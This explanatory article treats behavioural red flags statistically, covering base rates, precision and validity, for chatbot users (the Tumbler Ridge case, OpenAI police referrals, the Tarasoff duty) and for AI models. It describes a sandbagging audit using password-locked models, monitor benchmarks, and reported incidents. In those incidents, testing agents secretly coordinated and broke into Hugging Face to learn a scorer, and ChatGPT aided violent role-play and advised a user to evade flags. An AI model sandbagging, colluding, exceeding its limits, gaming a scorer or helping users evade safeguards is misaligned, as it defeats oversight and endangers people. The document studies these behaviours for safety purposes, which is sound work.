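# Behavioural red flags for AI systems and their users: validity, base rates and the evidence needed to act

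## What a red flag is and how its errors are counted

A red flag is behaviour, or the output of a detector that monitors behaviour, that marks a case for attention or action. Companies that build and run AI systems flag users whose conversations with a chatbot may point to planned violence, a risk of suicide or misuse of the product. They also flag the AI model itself when its conduct in a test or at work suggests that it is deceiving people, hiding an ability or acting without authorisation. Much of the vocabulary for judging flags comes from medicine, where doctors have long had to judge how far to trust a positive test result, and the same arithmetic applies.

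People disagree about what a flag justifies. Some want early action on warning signs, because a missed case can lead to deaths. Others distrust serious action on any flag for a rare event, because most such flags are wrong. Still others would base the response on the strength of the evidence and the harm each kind of mistake would do. The debate depends on several quantities that are easy to confuse.

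### A violent chat and a low score

Suppose a user describes a shooting to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems search users' content and behaviour for signals like this, using tools that include classifiers (programs that sort content into categories), reasoning models and blocklists. Trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context, because the same description could come from a novel, a history lesson, a political argument or a plan. They dismiss it, escalate it or treat it as a violation. If they see an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police, which is called referral. If the risk doesn't meet that standard, the company can still close the account, as it did in June 2025 with the account of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge attack in Canada.

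The AI example is a model that does badly in a test. Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that hides its ability, which researchers call sandbagging, could be deployed with too few safeguards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators could catch this. A red team prepared five models. It trained two to underperform unless the input contained a password and left the other three able to do their best, though it gave two of those three odd habits as decoys. A blue team, which did not know which models were which, had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers without retraining any model. It flagged all three honest models and one sandbagger. It recommended deploying only the other sandbagger, code-named Cedar.

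In both examples, the flag differs from what people are looking for. The reviewer sees text about violence but is looking for a plan, and the evaluator sees a low score but is looking for a concealed ability. The plan and the concealment are the *target conditions*, and every measure of a flag's quality compares the flag with its target condition across many cases.

### Four counts

Screening a case has four possible outcomes: the detector flags a true case, misses a true case, flags a negative case by mistake, or correctly leaves a negative case alone. In the first phase of the sandbagging game, the detector flagged one true case, missed another, and wrongly flagged all three negative cases. Five models are far too few for stable rates, and Taylor and colleagues say that their work supports no quantitative estimate of detection performance.

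*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) reworks data on 2,162 men who had a prostate biopsy. The flag is a high PSA density, the blood level of a prostate protein divided by the volume of the prostate. The biopsy provides the *ground truth*, an independent and trusted label of who has significant cancer.

| | Cancer on biopsy | No cancer on biopsy | Total |
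|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by PSA density | 489 | 1,400 | 1,889 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 263 | 273 |
| Total | 499 | 1,663 | 2,162 |

The *base rate*, or prevalence, is the share of all screened cases that have the target condition (499 of 2,162, or 23%). *Sensitivity*, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of cases with the condition that the detector flags (489 of 499, or 98%). The remaining 2% is the false negative rate. *Specificity* is the share of cases without the condition that the detector does not flag (263 of 1,663, or 16%), so the false positive rate is 84%. *Positive predictive value*, or precision, is the share of flagged cases that have the condition (489 of 1,889, or 26%).

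Papers on AI monitors often use other names for the false negative rate and the false positive rate. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that watch other models for misbehaviour, calls them the "miss rate" and the "false alarm rate".

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated down the columns of the table, from the true condition. Positive predictive value is calculated along a row, from the flag, which is what anyone who has to act has to go on. The measures can differ widely. This test catches 98% of cancers, but a flag raises a man's chance of cancer only from 23% to 26%. The test is useful for clearing people, since only about 4% of the men it did not flag had cancer.

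### Thresholds and AUROC

Most detectors produce a score, and someone must choose the *threshold* above which a case is flagged. The PSA figures above use a threshold of 0.08. Lowering it to 0.05 raises sensitivity to 99.6% and cuts specificity to 3%, while raising it to 0.15 gives a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 57%. Lowering the threshold of a given detector therefore reduces misses but increases false alarms. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes the same adjustment for flags on users. The company's systems had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity, so the company was tuning the thresholds. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which is discussed later.

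Researchers can compare detectors without fixing a threshold by plotting sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The result is called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a term from signal detection. *ROC Analysis* (Flach, 2016) gives the standard account of it. The area under the curve, or *AUROC*, is the probability that the detector scores a random true case higher than a random other case. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

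AUROC is popular because it summarises a detector in one number, but that number does not reflect the base rate. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) credits Saito and Rehmsmeier with showing that precision changes with prevalence in a way that summaries of the ROC curve do not. AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use, including those that flag half of all cases. The detector with the higher AUROC can therefore be worse in practice. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) reports an example with 503 violations among 4,200 decisions by AI systems. Two large language models serving as monitors had a pooled AUROC of 0.96, against 0.90 for a simple gate computed from a formula. At the base rate in the data, though, the gate's precision was 0.98 and the monitors' was 0.72 and 0.74, so about two in every hundred of the gate's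 flags were wrong, compared with more than twenty-five for each monitor. The trade-off was that the gate missed about a fifth of the violations.

### Bayes' rule

Positive predictive value follows from sensitivity, specificity and the base rate by Bayes' rule. Write *p* for the base rate. True cases that the detector flags make up a share of all cases equal to sensitivity times *p*. False alarms make up a share equal to the false positive rate times (1 − *p*). The positive predictive value (PPV) is the true flags divided by all flags:

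$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

The same rule has a second form that is easier to use in one's head. Odds are the chance that something is so divided by the chance that it is not, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The *likelihood ratio* of a flag is how many times more often the flag appears in true cases than in others, that is, sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. Then:

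$$\text{odds after the flag} = \text{odds before the flag} \times \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1 - \text{specificity}}$$

For PSA density the likelihood ratio is 98% divided by 84%, or about 1.16, which is why the flag barely changes the odds. The odds form separates the strength of the evidence from the rarity of what one is looking for, whereas PPV combines them. It also removes the need for a single cut-off. Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009), in *Likelihood ratios*, object that a cut-off forces conditions of graded severity into two classes. Each range of scores can instead have its own likelihood ratio, so that a score far above the cut-off counts for more than one just above it.

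*HALLMARK* (2026) studied tools that check reference lists for citations invented by a language model. The tools' ranking depended on the ratio of detection rate to false positive rate, and it stayed almost the same as the assumed base rate of invented references rose from 1% to 5%. But whether any of the tools was good enough to use depended on the base rate. With 2% of references invented, the best independent checker reached a PPV of only about 16%. By the odds form, its likelihood ratio was a little over 9, which is respectable evidence, but the odds before the check were only 1 to 49.

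### One case in ten thousand

OpenAI applies this reasoning to its own users in a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The footnote says that catching a useful share of unsafe conversations means tolerating some false positives. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The footnote gives no error rates, so suppose the test has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and a million people take it.

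Of a million people tested, 100 have the disease, and the test flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 who don't have it, or 9,999 people. Only 99 of the 10,098 flags are therefore true, which gives a positive predictive value of just under 1%. The test flags about a hundred healthy people for every sick one.

Better sensitivity would barely raise the PPV here, because a test that caught all hundred cases would still have a PPV of 1%. The false positives come from the much larger healthy group, and only a lower false positive rate reduces them. For half of the flags to be true, false positives must fall to about 99, which means cutting the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.01%. Overall accuracy is no guide, since a test that never flagged anyone would be right 99.99% of the time. The table gives the PPV for other combinations, with sensitivity held at 99%.

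| Base rate | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |

Each tenfold drop in the base rate requires a roughly tenfold drop in the false positive rate to keep precision about the same. A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate used to calculate it. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests monitors meant to predict unethical behaviour by language models, computes precision at an assumed prevalence of 8%. This is a rate of malicious queries by users, which it uses as the nearest stand-in for the unknown rate among models. Under its lenient standard, an informative monitor misses no more than 25% of true cases and has a precision of at least 70%. It finds none of its monitors balanced enough to deploy.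 A monitor exactly at that standard would have a false positive rate of about 2.8%. If the true prevalence were one in 10,000, fewer than three in a thousand of its flags would be right.

People consistently misjudge how likely a positive result is to be right, and professional training does not seem to prevent this. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight diagnostic problems that stated the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity, and asked how likely a patient with a positive result was to be ill. Depending on the problem, between 65% and 93% of the answers were wrong. The physicians did not score significantly better than the students, although senior physicians did better than junior ones, and participants tended to be confident in their wrong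 answers. Common errors include mistaking the sensitivity for the PPV and ignoring the base rate. Hefter and colleagues cite a German public health example of rapid coronavirus tests with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, in which a positive result was right 2% of the time when 5 people in 10,000 were infected and about 82% of the time when one in ten was. Earlier research found that people reason better with counts of cases than with percentages, which is a good reason to start from an imaginary million.

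### Messages, accounts, test runs and models

An error rate depends on the unit being counted. For users, the unit may be a message, a conversation or an account, and for AI systems, a single decision, a test run or a whole model. An error rate for one unit can be badly misleading when applied to another.

If a detector has a false positive rate of 0.1% per message and its errors are independent, an innocent account that has sent 200 messages has about an 18% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.999^200). Among a million accounts with 200 messages each, of which 100 belong to people with the target condition, the detector would flag about 181,000 innocent accounts. Even if it caught all 100 true cases, only about one flagged account in 1,800 would be a true case. A manager who mistook 0.1% for the rate per account would expect about one in 11.

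The assumption that errors are independent is surely false here. A crime novelist will set off the same detector repeatedly for the same reason. False flags are then concentrated in fewer accounts, so fewer than 18% of innocent accounts receive one. But the novelist's account now has thirty flags and looks far worse than an account with a single false flag. Multiplying the thirty likelihood ratios together would be a mistake, because flags with one cause amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

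Counting by account also helps find true cases, since a person who sends ten alarming messages gives the detector ten chances to flag them. OpenAI notes that a message can seem harmless on its own while a pattern across conversations suggests something worse. A detector that scores messages one at a time would miss that pattern. Prevalence also depends on the unit counted. OpenAI estimates that the share of weekly users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages that do.

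The sandbagging game shows the same thing on the AI side. The second sandbagger, code-named Oak, held back only on a set of hacking exercises. The blue team was right about the model as a whole, giving a 93% credence that Oak was sandbagging somewhere. On individual tasks, it gave 75% for the hacking exercises and rightly gave only 15% and 20% for a coding test and a science test, but its highest figure, 92%, was for a general reasoning test on which Oak was doing its best. This result is a success if a report counts models, but one hit, two correct clearances and one confident false alarm if it counts pairs of model and task. Running more tasks also gives an honest model more chances to be flagged. With a 5% false positive rate per task and ten independent tasks, an honest model has a 40% chance of at least one flag. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model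 systems* sensibly reports precision per decision and false alarms per episode, the longer run that contains those decisions.

### Three questions of validity

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which cases are true. Whether a behaviour should be called a red flag is a separate matter that depends on three questions.

A flag has what psychologists call construct validity if it measures the thing it is named for. A classifier for violent content measures violent content, so a company that labels its output "risk of violence" is also claiming that such content indicates a risk of violence. OpenAI gives as a reason for human review that automated systems may pick up a signal without capturing the intent behind it. A model's low scores are similarly ambiguous, because they may reflect sandbagging or a lack of ability. In the sandbagging game, the red team padded Yew, a small, honest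 model, with extra layers that did nothing, so that it looked bigger than it was. Yew performed as well as a small model can, but poorly for its apparent size, and the blue team was 95% sure that it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues call even their real sandbaggers an imperfect proxy for sandbagging in the full sense, because they trained those models to underperform on cue rather than strategically, to reach some other end.

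Researchers can check whether a flag agrees with ground truth by testing it on a *model organism*, a model they have trained to have a known unwanted behaviour. The term comes from the laboratory animals used in biology. In the sandbagging game, the password confirmed which models were sandbaggers. Each sandbagger had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password on at least one task, by a statistically significant margin, and the password could not contain any hint about the answers. The label "honest" was less certain. Nobody has a reliable way to verify that a model has lost an ability and is not hiding it, so the rules barred any honest model that scored more than five points below the model it came from.

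For users, the nearest thing to ground truth is usually expert judgement. In reviews for OpenAI, clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a chatbot's reply was desirable, which is arguably an easier question than whether a stranger means to harm someone. For rare conditions, errors in the labels lower a detector's measured accuracy as much as its own errors do. In a million cases, a perfect detector for a condition present in one in 10,000 would flag exactly the 100 real ones. Reviewers who label each case correctly 99% of the time would mark 10,098 as having the condition, nearly all by mistake. Judged against those labels, the detector would appear to have missed 99% of the cases.

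The third question is whether the flag predicts what happens next. A person may sincerely plan an attack on the day of writing and never attempt it. A flag on that person would measure the right thing and match the truth at the time, but it would still be a poor forecast. For a model, the corresponding question is whether its conduct in a test carries over to ordinary use. Someone deciding on a warning or a closer look may need only answers to the first two questions, but someone deciding whether to call the police is relying on the third.

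### Screening a model and screening a person

The formulas above apply equally to models and people, but the methods for checking a flag differ between the two. That difference matters more than any difference in error rates.

An evaluator can run the same model a thousand times from the same starting point, change one word of the input, remove an instruction, train a simple classifier (a *probe*) on the model's internal activations, or retrain a copy of the model. In the second phase of the sandbagging game, the blue team was allowed to retrain copies, and training Cedar on a single worked example from the test raised its scores sharply. The team's confidence that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. The same technique lowered its confidence that one honest model was sandbagging from 91% to 49%.

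The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time to retrain Yew or try the hacking exercises on Oak, and partly because retraining also raised the scores of some honest models. Taylor and colleagues add that models trained to respond to a password may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag without being trained to. A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, and repeating the test does not correct for that.

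A thousand runs of Cedar can also establish a great deal about Cedar while providing very little evidence of how a detector will do on the next developer's model. The study had only ten model organisms, and both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same original model. So few distinct models exist that the "base rate" of sandbagging among them is in practice less a frequency than an evaluator's prior degree of belief, and two competent evaluators may hold very different ones. By contrast, a large chatbot has enough users for a real frequency to exist, even if nobody can measure it well.

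A company cannot experiment on a user. A reviewer can reread a conversation but cannot replay it with a different reply to see whether the talk turns into a plan, and most of what would settle the question happens outside the chat. Acting on the flag also destroys evidence. An evaluator who suspects a model can retrain one copy and compare it with an unchanged one. After the police visit a person, no one can observe what that person would have done without the visit, so a prevented attack leaves the same record as a false alarm.

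## The case for acting early on warning signs

People who want companies to act early on warning signs argue that missing an attack does much more harm than checking on a user needlessly. A needless check takes up police time and frightens an innocent person, while a missed attack kills people. Suppose the attack is a thousand times worse than the needless check, and a check always prevents an attack. Checking is then worthwhile even if 999 flags in 1,000 are wrong. Real checks often fail. If a check prevents only one attack in ten, about one flag in a hundred has to be right. That threshold is still very low, so someone can accept that most flags for rare events will be wrong and still want them passed on.

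Another argument for acting early is that other people may be better placed to investigate than the company. A company sees what a person types but usually can't tell whether that person owns a gun or has threatened anybody face to face. The police or a relative may be able to find out within a day. On this view, a company makes a referral to ask someone with better access to look, and if it keeps the warning to itself, it has decided the question on the poorest evidence available. Investigators at OpenAI have argued internally for more referrals, and bereaved families and the government of British Columbia are now arguing in court that the company was required to make one.

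### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in the small Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. The Next Web (2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, which described scenarios of gun violence. Some saw an imminent risk of serious harm to others and recommended contacting the Canadian police. The company's leaders decided that the conversations did not meet its threshold for a referral, and OpenAI closed the account without notifying anyone.

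Van Rootselaar then used a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return did not catch. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* reports on an investigation by the magazine Mother Jones, which found that she had used the first account to discuss attacking a famous shopping mall. On the second, according to the magazine, ChatGPT advised her on how to avoid another flag by presenting violence as fiction.

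On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, and five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured. About ten days later, OpenAI acknowledged that it had flagged and banned her in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The company found her second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

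O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence on 26 February that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be about to commit violence without discussing the target, means and timing in a chat. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the account under the new criteria. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in the automated systems.

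This comes close to conceding the argument for early action, since OpenAI says it would now refer an account it had decided not to refer. But it made that judgement after the attack, and hindsight makes any warning look clearer. A referral would have reached the police eight months before the attack, and nobody knows what they would have found or done. O'Leary dates the work with outside experts on the new criteria to "several months" before her letter, so OpenAI may have begun to relax its standard before the attack. She does not mention anyone reviewing accounts closed under the old standard, though a review would have been a fairly easy way to act early.

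Families of victims soon filed seven lawsuits in California. In September, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reported 30 more, from plaintiffs who included school staff and students. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*), and the province announced its own suit later that month. By November there were 41 suits. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, have asked a federal judge to dismiss them all (Infobae, 2026, *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo*). The plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account thought the threat was credible. OpenAI replies that it had no duty to alert the police and that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects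 conversations with chatbots.

OpenAI also told the court that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that from November 2025 use of the account had fallen from about 30 messages a day to about three. These facts make it hard to argue that anyone could have predicted this particular attack from the chats. They also suggest that a company that waits for a named target will miss cases like this one, which was O'Leary's reason for relaxing the criteria.

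The judge has ordered OpenAI to make the chat logs public on 8 December, with limited redactions. She said a central issue in the cases is how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems. OpenAI could therefore lose because of what its chatbot said to Van Rootselaar, even if no court finds that it had a duty to report her.

### The argument inside OpenAI

Van Rootselaar's account was one of several that divided OpenAI's staff. The Wall Street Journal described a meeting in the summer of 2025 at which employees from investigations, operations, product policy and legal reviewed about ten cases to decide what should justify a referral to the police. According to a retelling in Mint, an Indian newspaper, the investigators wanted to notify the police far more often than the 15 to 30 times a year that was usual at the time. The legal team wanted more privacy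 for users, reportedly echoing Altman's view. The company said it worried that too many referrals would also cause harm, such as distressing a young person and their family when the police arrive unannounced.

Two of the accounts that staff discussed belonged to teenagers. OpenAI had reported one of them, a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting with ChatGPT's help. The other, a teenager in Texas, role-played shooting his teachers and classmates for hours at a time after school. He uploaded pictures of himself holding a gun, a map of the school, and photographs of cheerleaders he wanted to imagine killing. ChatGPT continued the role-play and advised him on where to enter the building. Employees debated reporting him, but the company's leaders decided against it. As far as the employees know, he has not committed any violence.

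The investigators' alarm at that decision is understandable. He had a real school in mind and apparently a real gun, and many threats involve less. But as far as anyone knows, leaving him alone has not led to an attack. Someone who favours early action can fairly answer that the good outcome doesn't show the decision was right, and that a visit to his parents might have been justified even if he was never going to shoot anybody. The same reasoning applies to Tumbler Ridge, where the bad outcome does not by itself show that the decision was unreasonable given what the staff knew in June 2025.

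### From 15 a year to 200 a quarter

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made "over 200" referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. At that pace it would make more than 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times the rate the Journal reported. The investigators seem to have won the argument, but it is hard to tell from these two figures how large the change is.

People familiar with the matter gave the first figure to a newspaper, while OpenAI published the second. The first counts cases and the second counts referrals, so if OpenAI told both the FBI and a local police force about one person, that might be one case and two referrals. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the announcement gave no figure for any earlier quarter or for the number of users or conversations the referrals came from. It also didn't break the referrals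 down by country, by agency, or by whether the threat was to a particular person.

The total also depends on what counts as a "law enforcement referral". OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation cases in the first half of 2026, separately from anything related to violence. Because this neighbouring category is so large, a small change in what staff file as a referral could change the total by more than the entire earlier figure.

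Some of the increase is very likely real, because OpenAI deliberately loosened its criteria. But a lower threshold produces more referrals whether or not the additional ones are right. OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories, one about an arrest in Brazil on 19 June, in the second quarter. The company has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a report on violence prevention. The report would be most useful if it included what the police found after each referral, but OpenAI has not committed to publishing that.

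### Two referrals and what came of them

The Brazilian case is probably the best argument for early referral. A 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo wrote to ChatGPT for about two months about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers, schools and churches. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry, which told the state police. Correio Braziliense's *Pai usou IA para planejar morte do filho de 8 anos* (2026) quotes a police officer as saying that the report arrived on 16 June, the planned date in the messages was 20 June, and his force arrested the man on 19 June. The police believe he wanted to stop paying child support. In one message he claimed that he had offered a hired killer 50,000 reais, but that the killer had backed out on learning the target was a child.

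The police found four bottles of unidentified substances at the man's house and a knotted rope, which they thought might point to suicide. The head of the state's cybercrime unit said everything the platform passed on proved true. The man admits writing the messages but denies that he meant to act on them, according to Gazeta News' *Alerta enviado após conversas no ChatGPT ajuda a impedir plano de pai* (2026). His lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot.

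The courts have not settled which account is right. A BBC article published in Turkish as *ChatGPT'ye oğlunu öldürmek istediğini söyledi ve tutuklandı* reported that the man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August because the investigation was running late. Prosecutors had not charged him. He had to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son and the boy's mother. Brazilian law normally recognises a crime only once a person begins to carry it out, so investigators were searching his phone for signs that he had taken a concrete step, such as contacting the supposed killer.

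In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He described a plan to wait outside her gym with flowers and shoot her if she turned him down. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May federal agents passed the records to the county sheriff. His deadline had already passed without an attack. Sheriff's deputies visited the woman and learned that he had been contacting her from new numbers each time she blocked him. She had kept screenshots of his threats. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans* reports that he was arrested on 29 May and lost his job.

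He pleaded guilty on 13 August to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone. The judge withheld a formal conviction and imposed eight years of probation, two of them with electronic monitoring. According to IBTimes UK's *'If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can'*, his lawyer told the court he had never owned the guns he boasted about.

This case supports the claim that a referral lets someone better placed investigate a warning. The deputies found a frightened woman and messages that OpenAI could not have seen. They confirmed that the man was stalking and threatening her, which he admitted, but it is unknown whether he would have killed her. If his lawyer is right, the claim about guns, which made the plan look most real, was false.

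In both countries the police received the user's messages without ChatGPT's replies, and the Brazilian defence has reasonably complained about this. Someone who reads only the user's messages may not be able to tell whether he volunteered a plan or elaborated on it over weeks because the chatbot kept asking for the next detail. If the argument for referral is that others can judge the warning better, they need to see the whole conversation.

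### A duty to protect

American law already has a rule for people who learn of a threat in confidence. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric patient at the University of California, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist notified the campus police, who held Poddar briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. Her family sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a mental health professional who has good reason to think a client poses a serious danger to an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Most American states now recognise some version of this *Tarasoff duty*.

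Supporters of early referral sometimes overlook that the therapist in this case did tell the police. The referral failed, and the court recognised a duty to the person in danger, which may require more than calling the authorities.

Anat Lior, a legal scholar at Drexel University, has set out how the rule might apply to AI companies. In favour of extending it, she notes that most of them already run systems that detect alarming conversations, so they often know of a danger. They are also freer to disclose it than therapists, who break a strict duty of confidence when they warn a third party. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law that binds chatbot companies in the same way.

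Her first doubt is about accuracy. Even trained clinicians predict violence badly, and neither classifiers nor content reviewers are clinicians, so a legal duty could produce many false reports, with real consequences for the people reported. Because a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, compared with a therapist's dozens of patients, there would be far more of these errors. If the duty applied only when a company knew about a threat, it could also encourage companies to avoid looking for threats. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits rely heavily on OpenAI's staff having read the account and argued about it, and a company that had never looked would have left no such record. Finally, Poddar named his victim, but many alarming chats name nobody. According to OpenAI, Van Rootselaar's messages never mentioned the school, so even a strict *Tarasoff* rule might not have required the company to act.

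Lior favours a narrow duty that would arise only after an automated flag and a human review, and would begin with the most serious and credible threats. Human review would remove most of the classifier's false alarms, but companies would still have an incentive to avoid reviewing unless the law also required it.

A court may soon rule on part of this. In October, Mark Stacey, whose wife died in the attack, invoked the duty to protect in a case against OpenAI. The company answered that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under Californian law. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether the reasoning behind the rule, that special knowledge of a serious threat brings some responsibility for it, should apply only to therapists.

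Lior also discusses a case in which the person at risk was the user. Jonathan Gavalas, of Jupiter, Florida, killed himself in October 2025 after forming what his father's lawsuit describes as a romantic attachment to Gemini, Google's chatbot. The suit alleges that Google flagged his account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content and never restricted it. If so, the number is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 38 flags may share one cause, and "sensitive content" is a far broader category than suicide risk. But Google could have had a person read the conversation, or ended it. Both actions are much milder than calling the police, which makes acting early much easier to justify.

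### A break-in by AI agents

The nearest equivalent of Tumbler Ridge for AI systems is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI established four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably done it, and moved to contain them.

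METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

Advocates of early action can reasonably say that tens of thousands of messages among agents meant to be isolated should have stopped the test. Their argument is stronger here than it is for users, mainly because the messages themselves broke the terms of the test, rather than because of the size of the harm. A violent chat is evidence about what its author may do later, and most people who write one will do nothing violent. An observer who sees the agents' messages doesn't have to predict anything, so the rarity of break-ins is no reason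 to ignore the messages. The observer still has to check that the log is accurate and that the rules did forbid the contact, but both are questions about the past, which engineers can usually answer. Stopping the test wastes some computing time and causes delay, but it doesn't send police to a family's home.

If a model scores low on a test of dangerous abilities, anyone who restricts it for suspected sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) is relying on an inference.

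The distinction between a forecast and an act also applies to the cases about users. The Florida referral has had the clearest result so far, and the harm in that case had already begun. The man had stalked and threatened a woman before OpenAI's report reached the sheriff, and he pleaded guilty to those acts. The Brazilian police have yet to show that the farmer did anything beyond writing, which is largely why they are still searching his phone.

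### Cases chosen by their outcome

Nearly all the evidence for early action was gathered in hindsight, which makes warnings look obvious. The public knows about the June 2025 flag because of the attack on 10 February 2026. Journalists and lawyers started from the attack and worked back to the warning.

Starting from attacks can at best measure a detector's sensitivity, and even that requires a full list of attackers who had used the chatbot, including those no detector flagged. By itself, the Tumbler Ridge case shows that the automated system caught one true case and that the people overseeing it did not pursue it further, so a more sensitive classifier would have changed nothing in June 2025.

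We can't learn the number of false positives this way, because it depends on how many other users wrote equally alarming things and hurt nobody, and those users don't make the news. Suppose that in the same year OpenAI's reviewers had read 20 accounts as worrying as Van Rootselaar's. Referring all of them to the police would have been an easy choice. If there had been 20,000, referring them all would have sent the police to thousands of homes for each attack they had any chance of preventing. OpenAI presumably knows roughly which number is closer, since it can count the accounts its staff escalated and closed, but its October announcement gave only the number of referrals.

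Successful referrals do not fill the gap in the evidence, because after an arrest nobody can see what the person would otherwise have done. The ten or so hard cases debated at the 2025 meeting are better evidence in one respect, since staff chose them before anyone knew how they would end. But they are too few to give a rate, and among those not referred, later conduct has been reported only for the Texas teenager, who has harmed nobody as far as the employees know.

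## The case against serious action on flags for rare events

OpenAI has not published how many harmless users write messages as alarming as a future attacker's. People who oppose serious action on flags for rare events expect the number to be large. Almost nobody is planning an attack, so even a small error rate among everyone else produces more flags than the real plotters do. If a company called the police about every flagged user, most of the people it reported would be innocent.

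Someone can hold this view and still think the detectors are good. In the earlier example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the test had 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, yet about 99 of every 100 people it flagged did not have the disease. A court that convicted on such evidence would jail about 99 innocent people for each guilty one, and hardly anyone would defend it because the test was "99% accurate". Opponents of serious action apply the same standard to harms imposed outside the courts, such as dismissal from a job, confinement in a hospital or a visit from armed police. They accept a flag as a reason to look for more evidence, but not as the only basis for a serious consequence.

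### Betting on the base rate

The classic statement of the problem comes from clinical psychology. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that a psychological test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate does by itself. A psychologist who knows that 99% of patients are well can be right 99% of the time by declaring all of them well, which psychologists call betting on the base rate. Rosen had argued a year earlier, in *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, that this difficulty affects the prediction of any infrequent event.

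*Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, a set of lecture slides (Vrieze, 2016), compares two imaginary clinics that use the same test, with a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 90%. In clinic A, 1% of patients have the disease, and a patient who tests positive has an 8% chance of having it. In clinic B, 25% have the disease, and a patient who tests positive has a 74% chance. These rates give the following mistakes per 1,000 patients.

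| | Clinic A (1% ill) | Clinic B (25% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients the test misses | 1 | 31 |
| Healthy patients the test flags | 99 | 75 |
| All mistakes with the test | 100 | 106 |
| Mistakes if the clinic declares everyone healthy | 10 | 250 |

The test more than halves the mistakes in clinic B and multiplies them by ten in clinic A.

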